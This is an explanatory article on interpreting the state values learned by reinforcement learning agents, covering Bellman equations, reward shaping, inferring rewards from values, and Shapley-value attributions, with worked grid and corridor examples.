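# Reading the state values a reinforcement learning agent has learned

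## What a state value is and where a person can read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and takes an action. The environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings, then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Designers set the agent's goal through the reward, for example by giving +1 for winning a game or −1 for every step a robot spends in a maze. The policy, usually written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It often gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

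Many of these agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from each state. A state's value can differ widely from its reward. For example, a chess position that is almost certainly won has a high value, even though reaching it brings no reward. People who want to understand an agent are interested in these values because they seem to show, on a single scale, which situations lead to reward and how much better one situation is than another.

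### The definitions

The quantity that a value predicts is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ is the reward for the step after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

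The state value is the return that the agent will collect on average if it starts in state s and keeps following policy π:

V(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

The E stands for the average over all the outcomes that randomness in the environment and the policy can produce. The condition "follow π" matters because a state has a value only under a particular policy.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse that action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

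Values of neighbouring states depend on one another, and the Bellman equation states how. In words: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. In symbols:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′,r|s,a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

The first sum runs over the actions, each weighted by its probability under the policy. The second runs over the possible next states s′ and rewards r, each weighted by its probability p in the environment.

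### A corridor with a prize

For example, an agent in a corridor of four cells always walks towards a prize at one end. Reaching the prize gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other moves give 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value one move from the prize is 1, because the agent collects the reward on its next move. The Bellman equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for two moves away, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for three, and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for four. The end state has value 0 because the agent has already received the prize, and a value includes only future rewards.

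Now let a second agent toss a coin at each step and walk towards the prize on heads and away from it on tails, staying put if it bumps into the far wall. The corridor and the reward are the same, and the values are lower everywhere:

| Moves from the prize | Value, always walking towards it | Value, tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.27 |

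Action values and advantages can be calculated from these state values. If the first agent, two moves away, took one step back before resuming its walk, it would land on the cell worth 0.81, so the action value of stepping back is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The value of the agent's current state is 0.9, so the advantage of stepping back is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. The advantage of stepping forward is 0 because this policy already steps forward.

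A real agent has to estimate state values from experience. One standard method starts with arbitrary values, often zeros. After each move, it shifts the old state's value a fraction of the way towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. The difference between that target and the old value is called the temporal-difference error. In the corridor, with zeros at the start and a fraction of one half, the first walk changes only the cell next to the prize, from 0 to 0.5. The second walk raises that cell to 0.75 and the one before it to 0.225. Values spread backwards from the reward over many episodes, and in a plain table a cell that the agent never visits keeps its starting value. A neural network used instead of a table estimates the values of unvisited states by generalising from similar ones, and those estimates may be good or bad.

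### Where the values sit in an agent

What a reader learns from a value depends a good deal on what the agent does with it, and agents differ here.

A Q-learning agent learns a value, Q(s,a), for each action in each state. It moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′,·), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It chooses the action with the highest Q, apart from occasional random moves to explore. Two moves from the prize, the agent has a Q-value of 0.9 for stepping forward and 0.729 for stepping back, so it steps forward. It has no separate policy, so a person who reads the Q-values sees the numbers it uses to choose.

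Search programs use values to compare positions. A simple program for noughts and crosses looks up the learned value of the board that each legal move would produce and plays the move with the highest value. Stronger programs look further ahead and apply the value function to the positions where the search stops. The method also works outside board games. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent with up to four candidate actions at each step. The experimenters tried each candidate for one step in a copy of the environment, used a learned value function to rate the resulting states, and executed the candidate that led to the highest-rated state. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of cases this way, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the candidates.

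An actor-critic agent has separate networks, or separate parts of one network, for its policy and its values. The actor gives the action probabilities, and the critic estimates values. The most familiar way to train such an agent is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and PPO uses the critic to estimate the advantage of each action it took. PPO then makes the actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It clips each update so that moving an action's probability far from its previous level doesn't improve the training objective further, which keeps changes to the policy small.

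In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. They set the clipping parameter to 0.2, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability below 0.8 or above 1.2 times its old level in one round of updates. The critic is used only during training. The actor computes its action probabilities from the state alone, so a developer can delete the critic afterwards without changing the agent's moves.

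Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish value-based methods from policy-gradient methods by what each stores. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, store values and derive a policy from them. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, store a policy and need values only to improve it. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent uses the return it collected in an episode as its estimate of value and then discards it, so there is no value function to read after training. Fox and Loewenstein still object to calling such methods value-free, because the learning rule has to measure how successful an action was, and that measure is the action's value.

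The choice of algorithm therefore limits what an observer can extract. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, built a toolkit that runs a trained agent and records whatever its networks provide at each step: action probabilities from policy-gradient agents, V or Q from value-based agents, predicted next states from agents that learn a model of the environment, and distributions of possible returns from agents trained to estimate them. One of their measures, riskiness, is meant to measure how much choosing the right action matters. When Q-values are available, it is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. They trained their own agents with a policy-gradient algorithm, so they instead used the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, which they expected to be similar to their measure of the agent's confidence. Confidence differs from riskiness,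 though, because an agent can be confident even when its choice of action matters little.

### Four ways of reading

The simplest way to read a state value is to look at the number. It is in units of reward, so a reader has to know the reward scheme first. If a win earns 1, everything else earns 0 and there is no discounting, the value is the estimated probability of winning. In Crafter, the agent gets 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 with each health point, so a value of 3 means about three achievements' worth of discounted reward. The number combines the size, likelihood and delay of rewards. In the corridor, 0.81 means a guaranteed prize on the third move, but an 81% chance of the same prize on the next move would have the same value. Sequeira and Gervasio rescale an agent's values to run from −1 to 1 across all recorded episodes and take high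 values as a sign that the agent is near its goals.

A value can also be read in relation to others, as a curve over an episode or a map over states, like the small map in the table above. On a larger map, the values can differ from the rewards. For example, suppose an agent moves at random on a grid of 25 cells and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move out of cell A earns a reward of 10 and puts the agent at the bottom edge, while any move out of cell B earns 5 and puts it nearer the middle. With a discount of 0.9, the value of A is 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterward. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward.

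To interpret curves, Sequeira and Gervasio use the slope of the value over the last few steps to measure how fast the agent is approaching its goal or moving away from it. They treat the temporal-difference error as a sign that something unexpected has happened. In the corridor, the value climbs from 0.729 to 1 as the agent walks, while the error stays at exactly 0 because every step goes as predicted. If a gust of wind that never blew in training pushed the agent from the second cell back to the third, the error would be −0.171.

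A rising value curve means progress only when the reward comes at the end. Naderi and colleagues plotted a Crafter agent's state values over an episode and found that they started high, fell steeply as the agent collected its achievements, and stayed flat near zero for most of the rest. The values fell because the agent had little left to collect, not because it was doing badly.

A reader can't tell from the number or the curve which features of the state produced the value, but counterfactual tests and attribution methods can help find them. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter changes one feature, holds the rest fixed and records how the output changes. Naderi and colleagues, for instance, replaced a ripe plant in front of the agent with an unripe one and compared the critic's two estimates. Attribution methods divide an output among the inputs. One of these, SHAP, assigns each feature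 its average effect on a prediction when features are added to the calculation in different orders. Sequeira and Gervasio use it to find which elements of a task raise or lower measures such as value.

The remaining place to look is inside the network, at the activations of the units between the input and the output. A researcher can train a probe, a small separate model, to predict some quantity from those activations. If a probe can predict the corridor agent's distance to the prize, for example, then the network encodes that distance, but the value may not depend on it. To find out whether it does, the researcher would have to alter the activations and see whether the value changes. Unlike the other approaches, probes let a researcher look for value-like information in a network that has no value output.

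### Whether values are easier to read than policies

One argument for reading values is that they rank situations. Two values from the same critic show which state the critic rates higher, and by how much expected return. A policy gives only a probability for each action, of which Crafter has 17. If the policy moves left with probability 0.7 in one state and 0.4 in another, that doesn't show which state is better for the agent. An observer can also check a value by running the policy many times from that state and averaging the returns. Naderi and colleagues go further and argue that a critic can predict returns well only if it has learned how its environment works, so reading the critic would reveal knowledge of the game's rules.

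A state value such as 0.81 is a forecast and does not specify an action. To infer the agent's next action from state values, a reader has to know which state each action leads to and assume that the agent chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest value. A PPO actor does not make this comparison when it acts. Quite different values can accompany the same policy, and an actor may choose a different action from the one its critic's estimates suggest.

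Values are also harder to learn than actions. Fox and Loewenstein note that it is often much easier to find out which action is better than by how much, so an agent can act well with rough value estimates. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* reports that its critic correctly ordered 57% of 195 pairs of candidate actions whose estimates differed. The median gap between the critic's two values was 0.008. In the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps, it ordered 71% correctly. A reader can therefore put some trust in a large difference between the values of two states, but very little in a small one.

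Even an accurate value leaves out most of the state. Naderi and colleagues list as a limitation of their agent that the critic compresses a rich scene into one number, and they suggest a structured set of values instead. Policies can also be interpretable. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) studies policies in the form of decision trees. Each branching point compares a weighted sum of the state's features with a threshold, each leaf specifies an action, and the depth of the tree measures its complexity. A person can follow a shallow tree from the top to an action and see the conditions under which the agent takes it.

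## What values imply about behaviour and priorities: the theory

An observer may want to use an agent's values to infer what the agent will do and what it is trying to get. Both inferences can work, but each requires facts about the agent or its environment that the values don't contain.

### From values to actions

Action values are the easy case. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q, so a reader only has to find the largest number. With state values the reader must know what each action leads to, calculate for every action

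expected reward + γ × expected V(next state)

and then pick the largest result. *ADP notes*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the easier route to the policy as an advantage of action values.

Even with a full model of the environment, this calculation gives the greedy action, which may not be the one the agent takes. In the corridor, the coin-tossing agent's values rise from 0.27 to 0.71 towards the prize, so the calculation picks a step forward in every cell, but the agent steps back half the time. A policy's values can be used to improve it, but the greedy actions match the agent's behaviour only if the policy is already greedy with respect to those values.

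For some agents the link is exact but less direct. Designers often add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices, so that it keeps exploring. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the best policy under such a bonus:

π(a|s) = exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / λ )

The bracket is the advantage, and λ is the weight of the bonus. Q and V here include the bonus as well as the reward. If two actions differ in Q by 0.1, the agent takes the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other when λ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when λ is 0.01. The same gap in value can therefore produce a slight preference or near certainty, depending on λ.

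State values can also differ between states where the best action is the same, and be equal across states where the choice of action matters a great deal. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example of each. In a small grid, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. The best action is north in all four squares, but the values are 8, 8, 9 and 9. The other example is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An optimal player always draws, so every position it meets has value 0, including one where it must block a line immediately or lose.

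### From values to rewards

A reader who knows the environment and the policy can also work backwards from values to rewards. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

expected immediate reward in s = V(s) − γ × expected V(next state)

For the agent that always walks towards the prize, the subtraction gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the cell two moves away and 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 for the cell next to the prize. Both cells have high values, but only the move from the second is rewarded. This is the theory's most useful result for a reader of values, because it separates what is rewarding from what merely leads to reward.

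The next state has to be the one that the agent's own policy leads to. Suppose a reader has the coin-tosser's values but assumes that it always walks forward. For the cell two moves from the prize, the subtraction gives 0.47 − 0.9 × 0.71, or about −0.17, and the reader wrongly concludes that the cell carries a penalty. With the right policy, the answer is 0. For the cell next to the prize, it is 0.5, since the agent steps onto the prize half the time. That figure is an average over the agent's actions. The reward for one particular action is its action value, Q(s,a), minus the discounted expected value of the next state.

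Inferring rewards from state values gives no sign of whether the values are wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the relation for all states at once as V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where V is the list of values, γ is the discount, T is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, R is the list of rewards and I is the identity matrix. The paper points out that for any list of values, some list of state rewards would produce it. A badly trained critic therefore also yields a reward function, but a false one. Even small errors can matter, because if the value estimates for two neighbouring states are each off by 0.05, the inferred reward at a discount of 0.9 can be off by 0.095, which is almost as large as the reward itself in a task where a single step gives about 0.1.

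Observing behaviour can't replace the values in this calculation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. Cao and colleagues show that, for agents trained with an entropy bonus, the missing information is the value of each state. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values, there is exactly one reward function for which that policy is optimal and those values are correct.

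They explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, because its probabilities must add up to 1. The state value supplies the one that remains. In Crafter, which has 17 actions, the policy would supply 16 of the 17 numbers needed for each state and the value would supply the last. This is a strong reason to read values, because they provide information about the reward that even perfect knowledge of the policy would not. However, the result assumes an optimal agent and exact values, while trained agents are not optimal and their values are not exact.

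### Why a high value is not a priority

An agent prioritises one outcome over another if it will give up the second to get the first. These priorities can't be read straight from the state values, because the values depend on how much the agent discounts delayed rewards as well as on the size of the rewards. Suppose an agent stands at a junction, with a prize of 4 one move to the left and a prize of 6 five moves to the right. Either prize ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, left is worth 4 and right is worth 6 × 0.9⁴ = 3.94, so the agent goes left. With a factor of 0.95, right is worth 4.89, so the agent goes right. The choice switches at a factor of about 0.904.

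Now add a third route straight ahead, where the agent has a 30% chance of winning 10 on its next move and otherwise gets nothing:

| Route | Prize | Chance | Moves | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | certain | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 6 | certain | 5 | 3.94 | 4.89 |
| Ahead | 10 | 30% | 1 | 3 | 3 |

At 0.9, the values rank the routes in the opposite order to the prizes. If all three prizes were certain and one move away, the agent would take the 10 over the 6 and the 6 over the 4.

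The agent prioritises the 4 in this one choice, since it gives up a 6 to get it. But if someone moves the right-hand prize one step closer, its value becomes 4.37 and the agent turns right, so the original choice didn't come from a general preference for the smaller prize. The values at the original junction don't show what the agent will trade for what. To find that out, an observer has to vary the size, chance and delay of the outcomes separately and see where the choice changes.

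A value can also be high because of rewards that no choice affects. In a task that never ends, an extra reward of 1 on every step adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to every state value at a discount of 0.9. As Cao and colleagues note, adding a constant to the reward leaves the policy the same. So a value of 14 for one agent and 4 for another is no evidence that the first agent will give up more to reach that state. (In tasks that can end, the constant does matter. With an extra 1 per move at the junction, left is worth 5 and right 8.03, because the longer route collects the bonus five times.)

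Differences between state values are a better guide to an agent's priorities than individual values. If one action leads to a state worth 4 and another to a state worth 2, a greedy agent with a discount of 0.9 will give up as much as 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 1.8 in immediate reward to reach the first. This figure measures how strongly the agent prioritises the first state over the second, provided the reader counts every reward the agent receives on the way. Designers often add rewards that a reader may not know about.

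### Shaping: different values, same behaviour

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot that gains 0.1 for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back may earn the most reward by pacing back and forth.

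Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ (phi), the potential, which assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see the effect, add up these extra rewards, with discounting, over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

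[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Only −Φ(s₀) survives. (In an endless task, discounting shrinks the final term towards zero. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the end states to zero.) Every return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does, and so

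V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Within a state, all the action values shift by the same number. The best action stays the best and every advantage stays the same.

Shaping can make comparisons between states misleading, because it can reverse the order of their values without changing which one the agent chooses. Suppose the two states worth 4 and 2 have potentials of 3 and 0. Their values become 1 and 2, but the agent still goes to the first state, because shaping has moved part of that state's value into the reward for reaching it. Moving there now brings an extra reward of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and a discounted future value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, for a total of 3.6. Moving to the second state brings no extra reward and a discounted future value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. (Both moves also lose the potential of the current state, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The difference is 1.8, the same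 as without shaping.

In the extreme case, a designer can use the optimal state values themselves as the potential. Every shaped state value in the corridor is then 0, so a map of them shows no differences between cells. The agent still walks to the prize, because a step forward earns 0 while a step back from the second cell earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, which was that step's advantage in the original task.

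The effect can also occur in agents whose designers did not deliberately shape the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential, Φ(s), added to its Q-values. Wiewiora proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), so an observer who saw only those values might infer that the two agents have quite different goals.

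Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling by a positive constant may make the agent's best policy worse on the original task. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, adds that their proof relies on an assumption about the transition dynamics that later work weakened. If the environment is known and fixed, many more changes are harmless. At the junction, for example, replacing the 30% chance of 10 with a guaranteed 3 changes no values or choices.

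A reader should find out the full training reward, including any shaping, before comparing the values of two states. If the shaping potential is known, adding it back recovers the unshaped values. The advantages are valid even when the potential is unknown.

### Making reward functions readable

Although the freedom to add a potential makes values harder to interpret, it can help people interpret a learned reward function. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward function, so developers train a network to predict one from human demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and someone then has to check what the network has learned. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose searching through all the potentials for the one that makes the learned reward simplest, and showing people that version. Since shaping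 preserves the ranking of policies in any environment, the simplified reward favours the same behaviour as the original.

They tried two definitions of simple. Under the first, a reward is simple if it is close to zero almost everywhere, so a person need only look at the exceptions. Under the second, a reward is simple if it changes little from one step to the next, so a person can follow the trend. In a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, they added shaping based on distance from the goal, the negative of that shaping, or shaping from random potentials. In each case the search recovered something close to the original reward.

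The method worked less well on rewards learned from data. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models in the same grids, on simulated demonstrations and on simulated comparisons, and even the simplified versions were hard to understand. The method worked better on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The simplified rewards were still noisy but much plainer than the originals. When they shaped the true reward by hand, the method produced clean curves, so they think the remaining noise shows real errors in the learned models.

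People who judge an agent's behaviour tend to reward progress as well as success. To imitate them in one of the mountain car experiments, Jenner and Gleave used the task's optimal state values as a potential and generated the comparisons from the shaped reward. A model trained on such judgements learns a mixture of what is rewarding and what leads to reward, which subtraction separates in a value function. Simplification helped most in this case. Jenner and Gleave warn, however, that the original and simplified rewards are equivalent only in their optimal policies. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so training on the two rewards may produce different behaviour.

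Earlier, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, had interpreted learned rewards without simplifying them first. They trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid where the goal appeared in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 if the agent has just covered the goal. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, suggested that the output did not depend on the picture from before the move, although computing the true reward requires that picture to locate the goal. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They tested this by editing the pictures. With the goal deleted, the output was close to 1. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, it was close to 0, and with many goals it was well below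 zero.

That is a clear success for reading a learned function directly, and it came more from counterfactual tests than from the maps. But when Michaud and colleagues trained agents in a grid that always had two goals, the faulty reward produced almost the same behaviour and returns as the true one, even though its outputs had shifted a lot. They conclude that existing methods treat every change in output as equally important, whereas multiplying all rewards by a large positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged and swapping the order of the best two states may change it completely. The same caution applies to saliency maps of a critic, whose output can also change without affecting what the agent should do.

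### Is the value or the policy simpler to describe?

Michaud and colleagues also studied rewards because they think an objective may often be easier to understand than the policy that achieves it. They expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand, but they expect that complexity to stay constant or grow slowly, while agents could quickly become more complex as they become more capable. They borrow an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a visitor driven to the airport by a local friend can't predict the turns but can predict the destination. This reasoning doesn't carry over to state values, because they depend on the reward, the environment and the policy together. The reward in chess takes one line to write, for example, but nobody has a short formula for the value of a position.

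Whether values are simpler than the policy depends on the task. In a one-way corridor of ten cells with a different prize in each, the policy is a single rule, "go forward", but there are ten values, each a discounted sum of the prizes from that cell onward. If the last three prizes are 5, 1 and 8, the last three values at a discount of 0.9 are 12.38, 8.2 and 8. The values can't be generated from anything shorter than the list of prizes.

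A combination lock is the opposite case. The agent has to press ten buttons in the right order, a wrong press ends the attempt, and opening the lock gives a reward of 1. The state-value function V is simple, since the value is 1 at the last press and is multiplied by 0.9 for each press before it. The policy is more complex because it has to specify ten arbitrary button presses. The Q-function also has to contain the code, because at each stage it gives a positive value to the right button and 0 to the others.

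Anderson (2000), in *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function*, argues that an optimal value function is probably at least as complex as the optimal policy, because it must mark every boundary where the best action changes and also capture how values vary between those boundaries. The argument works for Q, since choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state gives the policy, but it fails for V, which need not mark the boundaries at all, as the lock example shows.

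Anderson's experiment uses a row of 13 states with the goal at the far end. Action A moves the agent forward in states 1 to 4 and action B does so from state 5 on, so the optimal policy has a single boundary, between states 4 and 5. Most moves carry a penalty of 1, but entering states 8, 9 and 10 carries penalties of 7, 6 and 5, which makes the values change steeply there. Anderson tested two learning methods using a neural network with one hidden unit, which is enough to represent the boundary but not the steep stretch as well. The method that learned a policy directly settled near the optimum. Q-learning was close to optimal after 33,000 trials, although the network fit the steep stretch poorly. By trial 43,150 it fit that stretch well but chose the wrong action in states 5 and 6. It kept alternating between these two conditions. With two hidden units, Q-learning solved the task.

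This is one small task, and Anderson draws no general conclusion about the methods from it. But it shows that a critic's estimates of returns can become more accurate while the policy derived from them gets worse, so accurate values don't prove that an agent chooses well.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that much larger gaps exist. In one family of tasks, the agent receives a logic circuit, chooses which gate to compute next, and earns a reward if the final output is 1. Choosing a workable next gate is easy, and a circuit of fixed depth can compute the optimal policy. Computing the value at the start, though, requires knowing what the whole circuit will output, which is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. In another family, the agent either tries to satisfy a logical formula or gives up for half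 the reward. The rules of this environment are simple, but the policy and the values are both hard to compute (NP-complete). Feng and Zhong tentatively rank the model of the environment as the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the values. Their proofs cover tasks built to have these gaps, so the ranking may not hold for a particular game or robot.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this kind of complexity arises by chance. They generated 1,000 random tasks in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and each action moves it according to a graph of at most four straight pieces. In 8.6% of these tasks, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, the optimal policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of tasks. In one task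 they studied closely, the policy had 765 pieces and the Q-function about 40,000, which fits Anderson's argument. On more realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid and a robot hand turning a cube, they found no Q-function too complex for a large enough network to represent.

All these results count hidden units, gates or straight pieces, which may be quite different from how hard a function is for a person to understand. Dong and colleagues also construct a task whose optimal policy, at a discount of 0.9, switches between two actions so often that its graph has 2,048 pieces. Written in binary, the state is a string of digits that shifts one place to the left on each move, and the agent earns roughly 1 whenever the leading digit is 1. The whole policy is then one rule: if the eleventh digit is 0, take the action that flips it. The optimal value function is a fractal, with detail at every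 scale, and its formula is an infinite sum over the digits.

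## What a feature's share of a value explains

The values discussed so far belong to whole states. When a critic gives a position a value of 8, people often want to know which parts of the position led to that number. The usual tool for this is the Shapley value, which gives each feature of the state a share of the number. These shares are simple to calculate in small cases, but they are easy to misread.

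### Dividing a payoff among players

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then divide what they earn. Any group of players is a coalition, and a function v gives the payoff that each coalition would get by itself. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a parliament with 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A coalition's payoff is 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise, so no party can pass a bill alone, but any two can pass one together.

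If the parties join one at a time in a random order, a party's Shapley value is the average change in payoff when it joins. The second party to join always creates the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

The formula for player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ]

The sum runs over every coalition K that leaves out player i, where n is the number of players and |K| is the size of K. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of K come before i. The second is what player i adds by joining K. The small party adds 1 when it joins either large party alone and adds nothing otherwise. Each of these two cases has a weight of 1/6, so the small party's share is again 1/3.

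Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions (axioms):

- The shares add up to the full payoff, minus whatever the game pays with no players.
- Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two games.

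Without the condition about players who add nothing, an equal split would also satisfy the remaining axioms. The axioms make the division consistent, but they don't determine what the payoff should be, and what the shares explain depends on that choice.

### Features as players

To divide a predicted value, the analyst treats the features of the state as the players. The payoff v(K) is the value that the critic would predict if it knew only the features in K. A critic needs a complete input, however, so the analyst has to decide what to do about the missing features. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues average the critic's output over all the states that match the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it:

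v(K) = Σ p(s′ | known features) V(s′)

The baseline, with no features known, is the average value over all the states the agent visits. The shares add up to V(s) minus that average, so they divide only that difference among the features, rather than the whole of V(s).

The SHAP software package instead fills in missing features with values from other states, as if the features were independent. This can produce impossible inputs, such as a noughts and crosses board with eight crosses and no noughts, and a critic's output for such a board means little. But Beechey and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this method has the advantage of always giving a share of zero to a feature the critic never uses. Averaging over matching states can give an unused feature a nonzero share because that feature carries information about one the critic does use.

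### A share of −0.5 for a coordinate that changes nothing

The small grid from the previous section shows what can go wrong. It has two columns. Squares 1 and 2 form the bottom row (y = 1), squares 3 and 4 form the row above (y = 2), and the goals are at the top. As before, north is always the best action, with Q-values of 8, 8, 9 and 9. The agent starts in either bottom square with equal probability, so it visits all four squares equally often. For square 1, the predictions are:

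| Known features | Squares that match | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| x only | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| y only | 1, 2 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 |

If the reader learns y first, the prediction falls from 8.5 to 8. If the reader learns x first, the prediction stays at 8.5, then falls to 8 when the reader learns y. The change due to y is −0.5 in both orders, so its share is −0.5. The share of x is 0, and the two shares add up to the total change, 8 − 8.5, as they should.

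This correctly explains the prediction. A y coordinate of 1 lowers the value because the goal is two moves away instead of one. But an agent that couldn't see y would still go north and collect 8, so seeing y has no effect on how well the agent does.

Beechey and colleagues argue that a value function predicts the return of the original policy, which uses every feature. Averaging over a feature withholds it from the predictor, but the predicted return is still that of an agent that observes it. An agent that could not observe the feature might act differently and collect a different return, which the calculation does not account for. They conclude that the shares explain the value function as a predictor, not the agent's behaviour or performance. Their criticism applies to earlier studies that ran SHAP on value functions, for example in the emergency control of power grids.

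A Q-learning agent chooses by comparing Q-values, but a feature's share of the gap between two of them doesn't necessarily explain the choice, as the same grid shows. Going south is worth 7 in every square, because the agent either bumps into the edge and wastes a move or steps back to a square worth 8. Since this value is constant, every feature's share of it is 0. A feature's share of the gap is the difference between its shares of the two Q-values, so y's share of the gap between north and south in square 1 is −0.5 − 0 = −0.5. The gap is 1 in the bottom row and 2 in the row above, so y affects its size, but north is worth more than south in every square, so y doesn't affect which of the two the agent prefers.

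In noughts and crosses, a reader who treated the shares as a guide to what the agent needs to see would make the opposite error and conclude that it doesn't need to see the board. Against the perfect opponent described earlier, an optimal player's state values are all 0, even when the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must block the third square. Every average of these values is also 0, so all nine squares get a share of zero.

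### Taking the feature away from the agent

Dividing up the policy instead of the value solves only part of the problem. The quantity being divided is then the probability of the action the agent took, so the shares show which features led to that action but not whether the action mattered. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent at a junction where left and right are equally short routes. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign gets a large share of the decision, but the agent would do just as well without it.

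Their alternative, SVERL-P (for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, Performance), recomputes the return when the agent has to act without some of its features. First, they work out how the agent would act in state s if it knew only the features in K, by averaging its policy over the matching states:

π_K(a|s) = Σ p(s′ | known features) π(a|s′)

The agent then follows π_K in state s and its original policy everywhere else. The average return from s is the payoff for K, and the Shapley formula divides it as before.

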